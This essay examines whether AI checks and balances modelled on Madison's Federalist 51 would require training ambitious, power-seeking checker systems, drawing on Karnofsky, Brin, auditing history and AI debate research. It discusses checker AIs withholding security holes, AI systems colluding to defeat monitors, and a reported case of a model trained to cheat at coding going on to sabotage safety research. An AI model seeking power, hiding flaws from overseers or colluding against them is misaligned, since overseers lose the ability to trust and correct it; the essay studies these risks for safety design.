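# The objection that AI checks and balances require building power-seeking AI systems

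## Madison's argument, the proposals for rival AI systems, and the objection to them

In a system of checks and balances, several bodies share power and each can obstruct the others. James Madison, who helped draft the United States Constitution, gave the best-known defence of such systems in 1788. He argued that officials would restrain one another because each wanted to keep his own power. Several writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed the idea. They expect AI systems to become too capable for people to supervise unaided, and propose that other AI systems help supervise them.

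One objection to copying Madison's arrangement for AI is that his officials already wanted power when they took office, whereas an AI system has only the wants that its training gives it. So a designer would apparently have to build AI systems that want power and defend it, and fear of such systems is a large part of why people want checks on AI. Nobody seems to have published this objection in full, though parts of it appear across the literature on AI risk.

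A checker is an AI system whose job is to detect, report or block wrongdoing by another AI system. Ambition is wanting to hold and enlarge one's own power or position. Power-seeking is acting to gain or keep resources, access or influence beyond what the assigned task needs, whatever the motive. An ambitious system would probably seek power, but a system with no ambition might also seek it if power helped with its task. To say that an AI system "wants" an outcome means that its behaviour reliably works towards that outcome, whether or not it feels anything.

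### Federalist No. 51

Madison wrote *The Federalist Papers No. 51* for a New York newspaper, the *Independent Journal*, as part of a series urging the state to ratify the new Constitution. He wanted to stop the legislature, the executive and the courts from taking over one another's powers. He argued that external rules had proved inadequate, so the government's internal structure would have to keep each branch in its place.

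Madison first asks that each branch have "a will of its own". This means the members of one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and should not depend on another branch for their pay. He relaxes the rule on appointments for judges, because their work demands special qualifications and permanent tenure soon ends their dependence on whoever appointed them.

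Besides independence, officeholders need what Madison calls "the necessary constitutional means and personal motives to resist encroachments of the others". The means are legal powers, such as a veto. The motive is ambition, which "must be made to counteract ambition". Madison proposes tying each officeholder's private interest to the rights of the office. A senator then protects his own importance by guarding the Senate's powers, and so helps defend the constitution even if he cares very little about it.

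Madison thought officials might fail to use their powers of resistance, or might abuse them. He worried, for example, that a president with an absolute veto might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might treacherously abuse it on extraordinary ones.

Madison also admits that this arrangement is second best, since angels would need no government. Among people, the voters are the primary control, and rivalry between officials is one of the "auxiliary precautions" that experience has shown to be necessary. Opposite and rival interests make up for "the defect of better motives". Madison takes officials' ambition as he finds it and arranges the offices so that each official's ambition checks that of others. He doesn't propose making officials more ambitious anywhere in the essay. The political theorist Yuval Levin draws a related lesson from these essays in *The Separation of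 Powers*, writing that a system of government "is not a machine but an arrangement of people". Anyone applying the design to AI systems has to ask which parts of it depended on people.

Later in the essay, Madison considers a different danger, that a majority will oppress a minority. He sees two remedies. One is to set up a power independent of the society, such as a hereditary ruler, but that power may side with the oppressors or turn on everybody. The other is for the society to contain so many separate interests that an unjust majority rarely forms. He prefers the second, and much of the writing that favours many AI systems over one benevolent system repeats his reasons.

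### How training gives a model its goals

Developers do not write a model's goals into it line by line. They train a neural network, a very large set of numbers that fix the strength of connections between artificial neurons, and goals of some sort come out of the process. Anthropic, in *The persona selection model*, uses the word "grown" for this. (Anthropic is the company that makes the Claude models.)

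Training starts with pre-training, in which the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of human writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that to continue a story, a network has to model what the characters believe and want. In the paper's example, Linda wants a recommendation from her former colleague David, who is after the same job. A Claude model fresh from pre-training continues the story by having David protect his own prospects with a lukewarm reference. No one had trained the model to be ambitious, but its training data included writing about many ambitious people.

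Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant, largely by trial and error. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, describes the steps in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* on the blog Cold Takes. The system attempts a task and receives a signal about how well it did. The training procedure then strengthens some connections and weakens others, making successful choices more likely. After enough rounds the system is good at the task, but its makers still know little about how it works.

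This leaves behind a set of dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way across many situations, including ones absent from training. Generalisation, the spread of a lesson to new situations, can go far beyond what the trainers had in mind. Anthropic found that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and to express a desire for world domination. Marks and colleagues explain such results in terms of personas. On their view, a network learns many characters in pre-training, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what kind of character would act that way, and a character who cheats at code is more likely than most to be malicious in general. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. Longer post-training might give models goals that belong to no character.

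A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means. A chess program that aims at checkmate has good reason to keep its queen, but it will give the queen up if that brings mate sooner. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) summarises what it calls the standard model, which goes back to work by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom: a sufficiently capable agent will find certain intermediate aims useful for a wide range of final goals. Power is the obvious example, since resources and influence help with nearly anything.

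In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes several ways a model could come to seek power. If gaining power helped with many different training tasks, the model might develop a general tendency to seek it, or a habit of concluding that each new task calls for gaining power. It might also pick up a power-hungry personality from fiction or other pre-training text. None of these requires a designer to make the model ambitious on purpose. Amodei takes the risk seriously but does not think any of this is inevitable. He regards the usual argument for inevitability as a vague conceptual story that people mistake for a proof, and he points out that post-training can teach a model how to carry out a task as well as what to achieve.

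### Rivals with interests of their own

The physicist and novelist David Brin has argued for rival AI systems for years. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), he complained that most people in the field imagine AI as the servant of a corporation, an ever-spreading blob, or a single all-powerful machine. He thinks all three end in disaster, and proposes instead a population of distinct AI individuals who are held accountable for their actions.

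In a short piece for *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?*, a collection by Brin, Hanson, Godwin and others, Brin proposed that people reward AI systems with electricity and memory space for pointing out one another's faults, including faults that no human would catch. People should also refuse to do business with an AI system until it identifies itself. They can then set the systems against one another, as clients already do with lawyers. Brin repeats the comparison with lawyers in *Contemplating life* (2024) and the accompanying posts to argue against programmed-in ethics. Very intelligent beings who live under fixed laws will find ways around them, he argues, and only other beings of the same kind can keep up. He credits the approach to Adam Smith and the American framers. He held the same position in January 2026, when he described reciprocal competition as the only method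 that ever tamed human predators (Brin, 2026). His book *AiLIEN MINDS* again looks to the tools that modern societies already have.

The objection applies to Brin's plan because it would reward AI systems with memory and electricity. These rewards work only on a system that wants them, or behaves as if it does, and they are the kind of general-purpose resource that people worry a power-seeking AI would try to acquire. Brin does not see this as a drawback, because he thinks the new digital ecosystem already draws its inhabitants towards predation and that preaching will not change that.

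The Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with emerging technologies, makes a similar argument in its book *Gaming the Future*. The chapter on AI, *Welcome New Players*, treats the US Constitution as a successful attempt to restrain something more powerful than any citizen. Its drafters gave each official the least power the job required and set institutions against one another. They accepted that this would make government slower in order to avoid tyranny. The book recommends the same approach of "conflicting ends with limited means" for AI, arguing that this is more realistic than building one system with the right goals. A system that is a small player among many has its own reason to uphold the common framework, because the framework lets it use everyone else's work.

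The book accepts AI systems with drives to acquire resources or stay alive, as long as they can satisfy those drives only through voluntary cooperation. The argument depends heavily on that condition. The book concedes that the arrangement can break down if one entity grows to nearly the size of the rest of the world combined, and that AI systems might cooperate better than humans because they can make binding commitments to each other. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog reply to the book, raises a similar concern: the American constitution relies on politicians having a limited ability to collude, whereas AI systems might read one another's code or merge their aims into a shared goal. The reply gives the example of cats, which have been very successful at training humans to feed them and take them to the vet, though humans still cooperate to have cats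 spayed.

The objection mostly doesn't apply to other recent writing that invokes Madison, because much of the resistance in these schemes comes from companies, governments and citizens, who already have interests and don't have to be trained. Naam (2026), in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, wants many companies and open models to compete, with people using "each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs". He says he would reconsider if he believed that a single model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes a "Madisonian architecture" that balances AI, people, states and enterprises. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) attributes American success to checks and balances rather than to saintly presidents, and concludes that a model's good personality cannot replace democratic process.

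### Checkers with an assigned job

Karnofsky's sketch, which he also calls "AI checks and balances", starts with the tasks that the checking systems would do. If people worry that AI systems will find and exploit security holes in software to gain power, developers could train other AI systems specifically to find, expose and patch such holes. They could also train systems to criticise another system's plans, look for signs of dangerous aims in its internal workings, or audit its behaviour at random.

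Karnofsky argues in a footnote that rewards alone can give a hole-finding system reason to report what it finds instead of saving it for later. A newly found weakness often has no immediate use, so a system with a hidden aim might store it until it had collected enough others. But a system whose training rewards only finding and patching gains more from disclosure than from almost anything else it can do, and it scores very badly if it discloses nothing. With several such systems, each must find something the others missed to score even moderately well. If they differ enough that none can predict the rest, withholding a hole is risky because another system may well report it.

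The last step is a contest a little like the one in Madison's argument, but the systems compete for a score on a task. Each has an assigned objective, meaning a task and success criterion that the designer sets and that does not mention the system's own position. The auditor wins nothing it could keep and has no office to defend. Proposals to have AI systems debate one another before a judge are similar.

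Karnofsky has modest hopes for AI checks and balances. Auditors might develop unintended aims of their own and serve them better by keeping quiet about the worst problems. He also worries about whether the arbiter, the person, model or rule that decides which side of a contest has won, can decide correctly. An eight-year-old who hears one adult accuse another of deceiving him may have no way to tell who is right. The blog Bayesian Investor, like Karnofsky, prefers giving AI systems assigned jobs to balancing general-purpose rivals against each other. Following the engineer Eric Drexler, it recommends many AI systems with limited, specialised goals and a varied set of critics, any one of which could expose a conspiracy. It gives this approach a 50% chance of providing enough time to find something more stable, but doubts that ordinary software developers would make the effort unless concern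 about AI collusion were widespread.

### The objection in five premises

Put as an argument, the objection runs:

1. A check works only if the checker has a motive to use it.
2. The motive that makes checks work is ambition.
3. An AI system has only the motives that its training produces.
4. So the designers of AI checks must train ambition into the checkers.
5. Ambition trained into a checker will not stay confined to its contest with the system it checks.

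It follows that a Madisonian design for AI manufactures the danger it is supposed to contain.

Amodei and Bayesian Investor have published the statements closest to this objection, but neither says that the designer would be responsible for the checkers' motives. Amodei rejects a balance of power among AI systems as a sufficient safeguard, mainly because the systems share training methods, and perhaps a few underlying models, and so may all fail in the same way. Bayesian Investor objects that such a balance would at best leave humans in a precarious position.

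*Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, an essay on how to keep AI systems from going rogue, supplies a useful piece of the argument. An AI system goes rogue, in its framework, when its best rogue option beats its best well-behaved one. Three features of the system's motivation bear on that choice: how much it wants the power it would win (the essay's word for this is "ambition"), how much it dislikes the steps required, and how much it dislikes the result of failure. One rough way to write the condition is

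*p* × *A* − (1 − *p*) × *F* − *I* > *N*

where *p* is the chance of success, *A* is ambition, *F* is aversion to failure, *I* is inhibition about the steps and *N* is the value of behaving well. A designer who trains for ambition raises *A*. Watchful rivals lower *p*. If the training doubles *A* and the rivals halve *p*, the first term ends up where it began, and the only gain in safety comes from the greater weight on failure. A checker that lowered *p* just as far without wanting power would be the better bargain, if such a thing is possible.

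Replies to the objection dispute different premises. One reply to premise 1, that a checker must have a motive, is that some restraints involve no motive. *Gaming the Future* relies heavily on computer security that holds however intelligent the attacker is, and such security, like a lock, works without a motive. Where a check does require judgement, the premise is hard to deny but establishes little. If "motive" covers anything that makes a system act reliably, even a spam filter has one, and the argument then depends on the claim about ambition.

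Karnofsky's sketch denies that claim, premise 2. His hole-finders act because training rewarded disclosure, not to raise their own standing. Some scholars of government also doubt that ambition drives human checks. Rejecting premise 2 looks like the most promising way to defeat the argument, since the designer would then not need ambition at all. The weakness of this reply, which Karnofsky admits, is that a system can learn something other than what training rewarded.

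There is little dispute over premise 3, that an AI system has only the motives its training produces, though instructions given during use also shape behaviour. But training can produce motives the designer did not choose, and the step to premise 4 assumes otherwise. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous AI behaviour to arise from familiar traits, and the first they list is ambition, which a model can acquire from its training text. Brin and the Foresight Institute also dispute this step, arguing that AI systems will have drives of their own whatever anybody intends and that the sensible course is to set those drives against each other. If they are right, designers can use ambition without having to train for it.

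The claim that ambition will spread, premise 5, is a prediction about generalisation. The coding result makes it believable, since a lesson about cheating generalised as far as world domination, but the same work also gives some reason to doubt it. When Anthropic's researchers explicitly asked the model to cheat during training, the wider misbehaviour went away. They compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play and learns acting rather than bullying. Rivalry might stay contained in the same way if a model understands it as a part it has been asked to play, though cheating on request is much simpler than defending a position over a long period. *Gaming the Future* accepts that ambition may spread but denies that it does harm so long as coercion is impossible. The book slightly weakens its own case by expecting goals that begin as means to become goals that agents pursue for their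 own sake, as happened when evolution made parents love their children. A checker that guards its position only to do its job might, by the same process, end up guarding it for its own sake.

### Finding ambition and adding it

The largest difference between Madison's case and that of AI systems is that designers have at least some control over what their systems want. Madison had no such control over officials, so he set their interests against each other to compensate for a lack of better motives. A designer who could instil ambition precisely enough to keep it aimed at one rival could presumably instil honesty or diligence instead, and would then have much less need for rivalry. Without that precision, the designer has no good reason to expect the ambition to stay aimed at that rival.

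A defender of checks can fairly answer that developers have partial control over training. They aim at honesty, often get close to it, and cannot be sure when they have failed. A second system that watches the first could catch failures they did not notice. This is a good argument for having checkers but a weak one for making them ambitious, because what matters is that the checker fails on different occasions from the system it watches. Amodei's point about shared training methods is relevant here. Human officials naturally differ a great deal, but two AI systems built from the same underlying model may not, however strongly they are trained to oppose each other.

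The comparison with Madison is closer if models become ambitious without developers intending it. A developer who suspects that every available system already seeks power, and who cannot train this out, is in roughly Madison's position, and setting those systems against each other would not necessarily make them worse. Brin writes as though this were already the situation. The evidence from Marks and colleagues suggests that it is possible but does not establish it. Networks certainly learn to imitate ambitious characters, among others, but post-training pushes them towards a helpful one, and experiments are needed to find out how often the ambitious ones still appear.

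## Which motives a check needs, judged from human institutions

Premise 2 is that ambition is the motive that makes checks work. Human institutions are a good test of this, because people have checked one another for centuries and for many different reasons.

Checking involves at least four jobs. Suppose a bank employs an inspector to watch its traders, and one trader is hiding losses. The inspector has to notice the losses, then report the trader or freeze his account. If his manager threatens to have her transferred, she has to withstand the threat, and if the trader offers her part of his bonus, she has to refuse it. She might be good at some of these jobs and bad at others, and they don't all need the same motive.

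| Job | Weakest motive that would do | What ambition does |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing wrongdoing | Wanting to do the search well | Very little |
| Acting on it | Any reward or sense of duty that outweighs the trouble of reporting | Helps if the wrongdoing threatens the checker's own power |
| Withstanding threats or removal | Nothing extra if someone else protects the post; otherwise, caring more about the job than about the threatened loss | Helps or hurts, depending on what the checker stands to lose |
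| Refusing a deal | Not wanting what the other side can offer | Usually hurts |

The last two rows are less obvious than the others. Once the inspector has noticed the losses, she will report them, roughly, when

*r* − *c* > *q* × *t* + *b*

where *r* is what she gains by reporting, *c* is the trouble it causes her, *t* is what she would lose if the manager carried out his threat, *q* is the chance that he can, and *b* is the value to her of the trader's offer. Ambition raises *r* when the wrongdoing is an attack on her own powers, which is the case Madison had in mind. But it may also raise *t* and *b*, since somebody who values her position loses more by dismissal and gains more from a promotion. A bank that makes her post secure brings *q* close to zero, and one that stops traders from paying inspectors does the same for *b*. After that, quite a small *r* is enough.

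The framers of the American constitution seem to have worried about deals of this kind. They barred members of Congress from holding another federal office at the same time, and from taking, before their term ran out, any federal post that was created, or whose pay was raised, during that term. Without such rules, a president could win an ambitious senator's support by offering him a job.

### Whether officials want power for their branch

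Madison's design needs officials who are ambitious on behalf of their own branch. *Separation of Powers with Checks and Balances*, a Bill of Rights Institute essay for students, makes the usual argument that members of Congress will guard its power jealously because they owe neither their authority nor their election to the president or the courts.

The law professor Daryl Levinson criticized this reasoning in "Empire-Building Government in Constitutional Law" (2005). Judges and scholars often assume that government bodies try to expand their powers and budgets, much as firms try to increase their profits. Levinson replied that officials seldom gain personally when the body they run grows. Members of Congress want to win re-election and pass policies that they and their voters like, and a stronger Congress sometimes helps them do that but often makes no difference.

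Levinson's most telling evidence is that Congress readily gives power away. In many statutes, it sets a popular goal, such as clean air, and leaves the hard choices to an agency. Members can then take credit for the goal and blame the agency when its rules annoy people. A legislature trying to expand its power would presumably keep those choices for itself.

The problem is worse in a branch with many members. A senator who spends a month resisting an encroachment by the president gives up that whole month, but shares the benefit with ninety-nine colleagues who may not have helped. Elizabeth Magill argues more generally in *Beyond Powers and Branches in Separation of Powers Law* that a branch is not a single actor, because the people inside it have varying incentives. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule go further. According to *Separation of Powers Metatheory*, they think the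 separation of powers has collapsed, and that Madison was wrong to expect ambition to make officials support their institutions.

### Party loyalty

Levinson then worked with Richard Pildes of New York University to explain what does make the branches check each other. Their article, "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" (2006), challenged the familiar account of the separation of powers by arguing that competition between the branches depends on party loyalty. When different parties hold the presidency and Congress, the branches compete much as Madison expected. When one party holds both, its members in Congress have more to gain from the president's success than from his embarrassment, and most of the competition disappears.

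Some of their evidence is historical. National parties formed within a few years of ratification, and politicians soon cooperated across the branches with members of their own party. In the 1952 case about President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, Justice Robert Jackson observed that party loyalty extends a president's control into the other branches. In *Delegating Powers* (1999), a statistical study of major postwar laws, the political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found that Congress gave the executive less discretion when government was divided between the parties.

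New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* similarly argues that notable clashes between the branches during the Trump administration would not have happened under unified government. It extends the point to the courts, where liberal judges led the resistance to President Trump's travel ban and a conservative Supreme Court let the ban stand.

This evidence makes it hard to tell whether members of Congress resist a president to win power for their party or because they dislike what he is doing, since a Congress controlled by the other party also tends to disagree with him about policy. Elinson (2023), in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers*, argues that scholars who stress fights between parties have underestimated the fights within them. Elinson uses the impeachments of Presidents Clinton and Trump, and attempts to reform immigration, healthcare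 and social security law, to argue that ideological divisions inside a party strongly affect how far a president threatens Congress's authority. So knowing whether one party controls both branches is not enough to predict whether Congress will act as a check.

A defender of premise 2 could reply that parties want to win office, so perhaps ambition still drives the checks, but it is the ambition of parties rather than branches. That seems partly right. But Congress has plenty of ambitious members under unified government too, and if Levinson and Pildes are correct, those members do much less checking. Ambition doesn't produce a check unless the ambitious person gains from catching the other side. Similarly, two AI systems that wanted power but shared most of their aims would resemble a president and Congress of the same party, and making both more ambitious would not make them better checks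 on each other.

### The best defence of Madison

Madison's defenders can argue that parties need the means to compete. In a parliamentary system the majority in the legislature normally chooses the government, so rival parties rarely control the two. Under the American constitution, presidents and legislators are elected separately, so rival parties can hold different branches, and each branch has legal powers it can use against the others. On this view Madison got the design right and was wrong only in expecting officials to use those powers out of loyalty to their branch rather than their party.

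Madison had a less bleak view of people than his famous line about ambition suggests. *The Classic Concept*, a chapter on the origins of the American system, traces the framers' view of human nature to the French philosopher Montesquieu, who thought people were a mixture of good and bad. *The Federalist Papers* include Alexander Hamilton's description of men as "ambitious, vindictive and rapacious", but No. 55 says that other human qualities justify some esteem and confidence. On this reading, ambition is a backup for when public spirit is lacking, and it need not explain every check.

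Officials have also sometimes defended an institution against their own side. In 1946 Congress cut its committees from 48 to 19 in the House and from 33 to 15 in the Senate, and gave them clearer responsibility for overseeing the executive. The political scientist Eric Schickler found that a wish to strengthen Congress was an important motive. This is probably the best evidence for Madison's own mechanism, though the case is eighty years old.

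More recent examples come from lawyers inside the executive branch. In March 2004 James Comey, acting as attorney general while John Ashcroft was in hospital, refused to approve a surveillance programme he considered unlawful, and Ashcroft supported him. George W. Bush had appointed both men, and the programme was his. Comey and several colleagues prepared to resign, and Bush agreed to changes. In 2011 senior lawyers at the Justice and Defense Departments objected on legal grounds to Barack Obama's continued military action in Libya, but Obama sided with other lawyers who told him he could go on.

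These lawyers show that institutional loyalty exists, but they are poor examples of ambition because they wanted to limit what their own branch could do. Jack Goldsmith, who ran the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes a political appointee as a temporary steward who wants to preserve the institution's values and reputation. Comey's threat worked because he was willing to lose his job, and someone determined to keep it would have been easier to pressure.

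A checker who doesn't mind losing the post is hard to threaten, but somebody can still replace him with a more obedient one. In October 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. Richardson resigned instead, his deputy also refused, and the next official in line carried out the order. The public outcry then forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor.

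### Who monitors the monitor

Economists have a version of premise 2 in which a stake in the result replaces ambition. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz set it out in "Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization" (1972), a paper about why firms exist. They imagine two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Anyone can see how much the pair loads in a day, but nobody can tell from the total how hard each man lifted. A man who slacks gets all the benefit of resting but bears only part of the loss in output.

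The team may therefore do better if someone specialises in monitoring how hard people work. But the monitor might slack too, and so might a second monitor hired to supervise the first. Alchian and Demsetz's solution is to let the monitor keep whatever remains of the team's earnings after everyone else has been paid, which makes the monitor what economists call the residual claimant.

Suppose the team earns $1,000 a week when everybody works properly and $800 when they slack, and the workers' wages total $700. A monitor on a fixed wage of $150 earns the same either way. A monitor who keeps what is left after wages earns $300 in a good week and $100 in a bad one. Nobody needs to watch him closely, because he loses $200 a week if he lets the workers slack.

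Essential Scholars (2023), in a guide to UCLA economists, contrasts this monitor with the leader of a student group writing a research paper. The leader couldn't expel a student who did no work, and confronting one meant quarreling with someone who would be around for the rest of the course. So the leader had little incentive to look for shirking, and some students shirked. The professor tolerated this because other arrangements would probably have been more trouble than they were worth.

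The argument works with money because it requires only that the monitor's reward rise and fall with the quality of the monitoring. Alchian and Demsetz play down the power that employers have over workers, comparing an instruction to type a letter with a customer's request for a particular brand of tuna. The monitor does need certain rights, such as the right to observe and replace workers, which correspond to Madison's "constitutional means". But a monitor can use such rights every day without wanting more.

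Money isn't a perfectly safe reward, because it can buy power. The same concern applies to plans like Brin's, which would reward AI systems with memory and electricity. A score on a task is a narrower reward, because the system can't spend it. The score can still depend on how well the system checks, which is the condition the economists' argument relies on.

The argument also shows that a checker's stake has to be in whatever the check is supposed to protect. The residual claimant profits when the firm profits, so he has good reason to catch a worker who slacks off but almost none to catch one who cheats the customers.

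### Checkers who gain little power

Company auditors are checkers with little power to gain. An auditor who exposes false accounts doesn't get to run the company. The law protects auditors' work by requiring public companies to have audits, and an audit firm with many clients has a reputation to lose. One might expect that legal protection and the firm's reputation would be enough to keep auditors honest.

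They were not enough at Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in partnerships. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and another $27 million for consulting and other work. The Powers Report (2002), commissioned by Enron's own board, found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on two groups of these partnerships, on top of its regular audit fees, and concluded that Andersen had failed in its professional responsibilities.

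Andersen noticed some of the trouble. Carl Bass, a partner in the group that advised its auditors on difficult accounting questions, objected to several of Enron's methods. Internal records that congressional investigators released in 2002 show that the team working for Enron overrode his advice. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters. Bass had no protection against removal, and his employer had a strong interest in keeping the client happy. More ambition probably wouldn't have helped, because Andersen was already ambitious and its ambitions depended on Enron.

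Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, took the hiring of auditors away from company managers, and created a board to inspect audit firms. None of these measures gives auditors more power over their clients or relies on auditors wanting such power.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that reforms of this kind can work. Industrial plants there had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe changing the rules for a random set of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, had some of the readings re-measured and, in the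 second year, also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution. The researchers made several changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed, but the auditors became more honest without coming to want power.

Judges have stronger protection than auditors. Federal judges in the United States hold office "during good Behaviour", which in practice usually means for life, and Congress can't cut their pay. Hamilton defended these rules in *The Federalist Papers*, arguing that power over a man's livelihood amounts to power over his will. He also described the courts as having "neither force nor will, but merely judgment". This description seems to conflict with Madison's demand that each branch have a will of its own, and it suggests that even the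 framers didn't expect every check to depend on ambition.

Secure tenure protects against threats better than against shared loyalties. A judge whom nobody can dismiss may still side with the president who appointed him, as New America's account of the travel ban suggests. But in 1974 the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand over his White House recordings in an 8–0 ruling that three of his own appointees joined, and he resigned the following month.

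Defence lawyers are the closest of these checkers to the rivals that Brin describes, since their job is to oppose the prosecution. Yet a defence lawyer who wins gets none of the prosecutor's powers. Confidentiality rules protect their conversations with clients, and the prosecution can't dismiss them. Their weak point is often their dependence on somebody else. Philadelphia's courts assigned one in five poor murder defendants to salaried public defenders, in effect at random, and the rest to private lawyers whom judges appointed for low, mostly flat fees. James Anderson and Paul Heaton compared the results in "How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?" (2012). The public defenders' clients had a 19% lower conviction rate for murder and were 62% less likely to receive a life sentence.

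Anderson and Heaton think the appointed lawyers did worse than public defenders partly because they relied on judges for future work, and judges may prefer lawyers who don't drag cases out. A flat fee also gave them little reason to prepare. The public defenders had steady salaries and colleagues to help them. Neither group stood to gain power from an acquittal, so the kind of ambition Madison described can't explain the difference.

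Premise 2 therefore looks false as a general claim about checks, but these cases don't show that an assigned objective would be enough for an AI checker. Auditors and lawyers also have motives that their employers didn't supply, including conscience, professional pride and fear of prison, and these can make up for weak formal incentives. An AI checker might have some equivalent from its training, or it might have only the objective its designers gave it.

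A defender of premise 2 could also reply that protected checkers still depend on other people's ambition. Judges keep their independence partly because politicians and voters would resist an attack on the courts, and some of those politicians are guarding their own power. This reply has some merit, but people could protect an AI checker too, and no designer has to supply their ambition. The arrangement then depends on whether those people can tell when somebody is pressuring the checker, which may be much harder with an AI system than it was with Carl Bass.

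## Assigning rivalry as a task: advocates, debaters and watchdogs

A prosecutor and a defence lawyer oppose each other because other people gave them opposite jobs. The main reply to the objection is that AI designers can do the same. They can train one system to look for another's mistakes by rewarding it for exposing them, and neither system has to care about its own power.

A program can become a formidable opponent when its objective covers only the outcome of a game. DeepMind's AlphaZero did this in 2017, when it learned chess by self-play, playing both sides and learning from the results. But AlphaZero had information only about the board, so it could not have pursued anything else. The reply to the objection must also work for a language model that argues about a company's code, which has a good deal of information about the company, the code and itself.

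### Paying two people to disagree

Economists had a version of the reply long before it was applied to AI. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) asked why courts and governments so often listen to people who argue for one side when they could have a neutral investigator look into both. Their answer depends on how a decision-maker can pay for information, as a simplified version of their model shows.

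Suppose a regulator has to tighten a pollution limit, loosen it or leave it alone. There may be good evidence for tightening it and, separately, for loosening it. The regulator moves the limit if it sees evidence for only one direction, and leaves it alone if it sees evidence for both or neither. Looking into one side costs an investigator *K* and turns up evidence with probability *x*. Nobody can fake the evidence, but the regulator can't see how hard anybody looked, so it has to base pay on the final decision. It also can't fine an investigator who reports no evidence.

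A neutral investigator has an awkward incentive here. The regulator can't pay him for leaving the limit alone, because he could earn that money by staying at home. So it pays him a fee *w* if the limit changes. If he looks into one side, the limit changes with probability *x*. If he looks into both, it changes with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), because evidence on both sides cancels out. He will bother with the other side only if the extra chance of a fee covers the cost of the extra search:

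*x*(1 − 2*x*)*w* ≥ *K*

Once *x* reaches one half, no fee is large enough.

Now suppose the regulator hires two advocates and pays each of them only if the decision goes his way. An advocate wins when he finds evidence and his opponent doesn't, so he will search as long as

*x*(1 − *x*)*w* ≥ *K*

Advocates need smaller fees than a neutral investigator does. If a search costs $1,000 and succeeds 40% of the time, the neutral investigator needs a fee of $12,500, and he collects $6,000 on average for work that costs him $2,000. Each advocate needs a fee of about $4,170 for a win, and together they collect $2,000 on average, which just covers their costs.

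A neutral investigator who has found evidence for tightening the limit loses his fee if he then finds evidence against it. An advocate never faces this conflict, because someone else is assigned to find the evidence against his side.

The two advocates in this model want fees rather than power, and each would argue the opposite side for the same money. Dewatripont and Tirole also examine a drawback of the arrangement, which is that advocates have a reason to hide or distort evidence that hurts their side. The advantage of using advocates also depends partly on the rule that their pay is based on the decision, since a regulator who could recognise good evidence might pay for each piece instead. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, allows contracts that reward the information itself and still finds partisan agents cheaper to hire than impartial ones.

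### How AI debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar arrangement for AI systems in 2018, in *AI Safety via Debate*. They wanted a way to train models on questions that people can't answer for themselves. A round of debate goes like this:

1. Two models of equal ability, often copies of one model, receive a question.
2. One of them defends an answer, and the other defends a different answer or attacks the one on offer.
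3. They take turns to argue, and each can respond to what the other has said.
4. An arbiter, which researchers on debate usually call the judge, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum. Training then adjusts the models to win more often.

Suppose two models debate whether a 400-page contract lets a supplier raise its prices. One argues that it doesn't. The other points to a clause on page 312 that seems to allow increases, and the first replies that a definition on page 9 excludes this supplier. The arbiter now has only two short passages to read. Proponents of debate hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, in which case true answers would tend to win and the models would learn to give them.

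There is some mathematics behind this hope. In the account that Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, give of the earlier theory, a model called the proposer defends an answer *y* to a question *x*. The two models take turns to produce arguments *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, and the arbiter *v* then accepts or rejects the answer. For suitable questions, *y* is correct exactly when

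∃*c*₁ ∀*c*₂ ∃*c*₃ … ∀*c*₂ₙ : *v*(*x*, *y*, *c*₁, …, *c*₂ₙ) = true

The proposer has an opening argument and, whatever its opponent replies, a further argument, and so on until the arbiter accepts. If both sides play perfectly, an arbiter who can do only quick calculations could settle any problem in the class PSPACE this way. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may need an extremely long time.

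Perfect play is a large assumption. Lechner and colleagues point out that training may not find a winning argument even if one exists. A dishonest debater may also be able to hide its error by splitting a false claim into many smaller ones, so that its opponent can't tell which one is wrong.

### Whether an opponent helps the arbiter

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier experiments on debate. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer hard questions about a text. Later debates did help when the debaters could read a passage that the arbiter couldn't see. When the debaters lacked that advantage, arbiters did not reliably answer better with a debate than alone.

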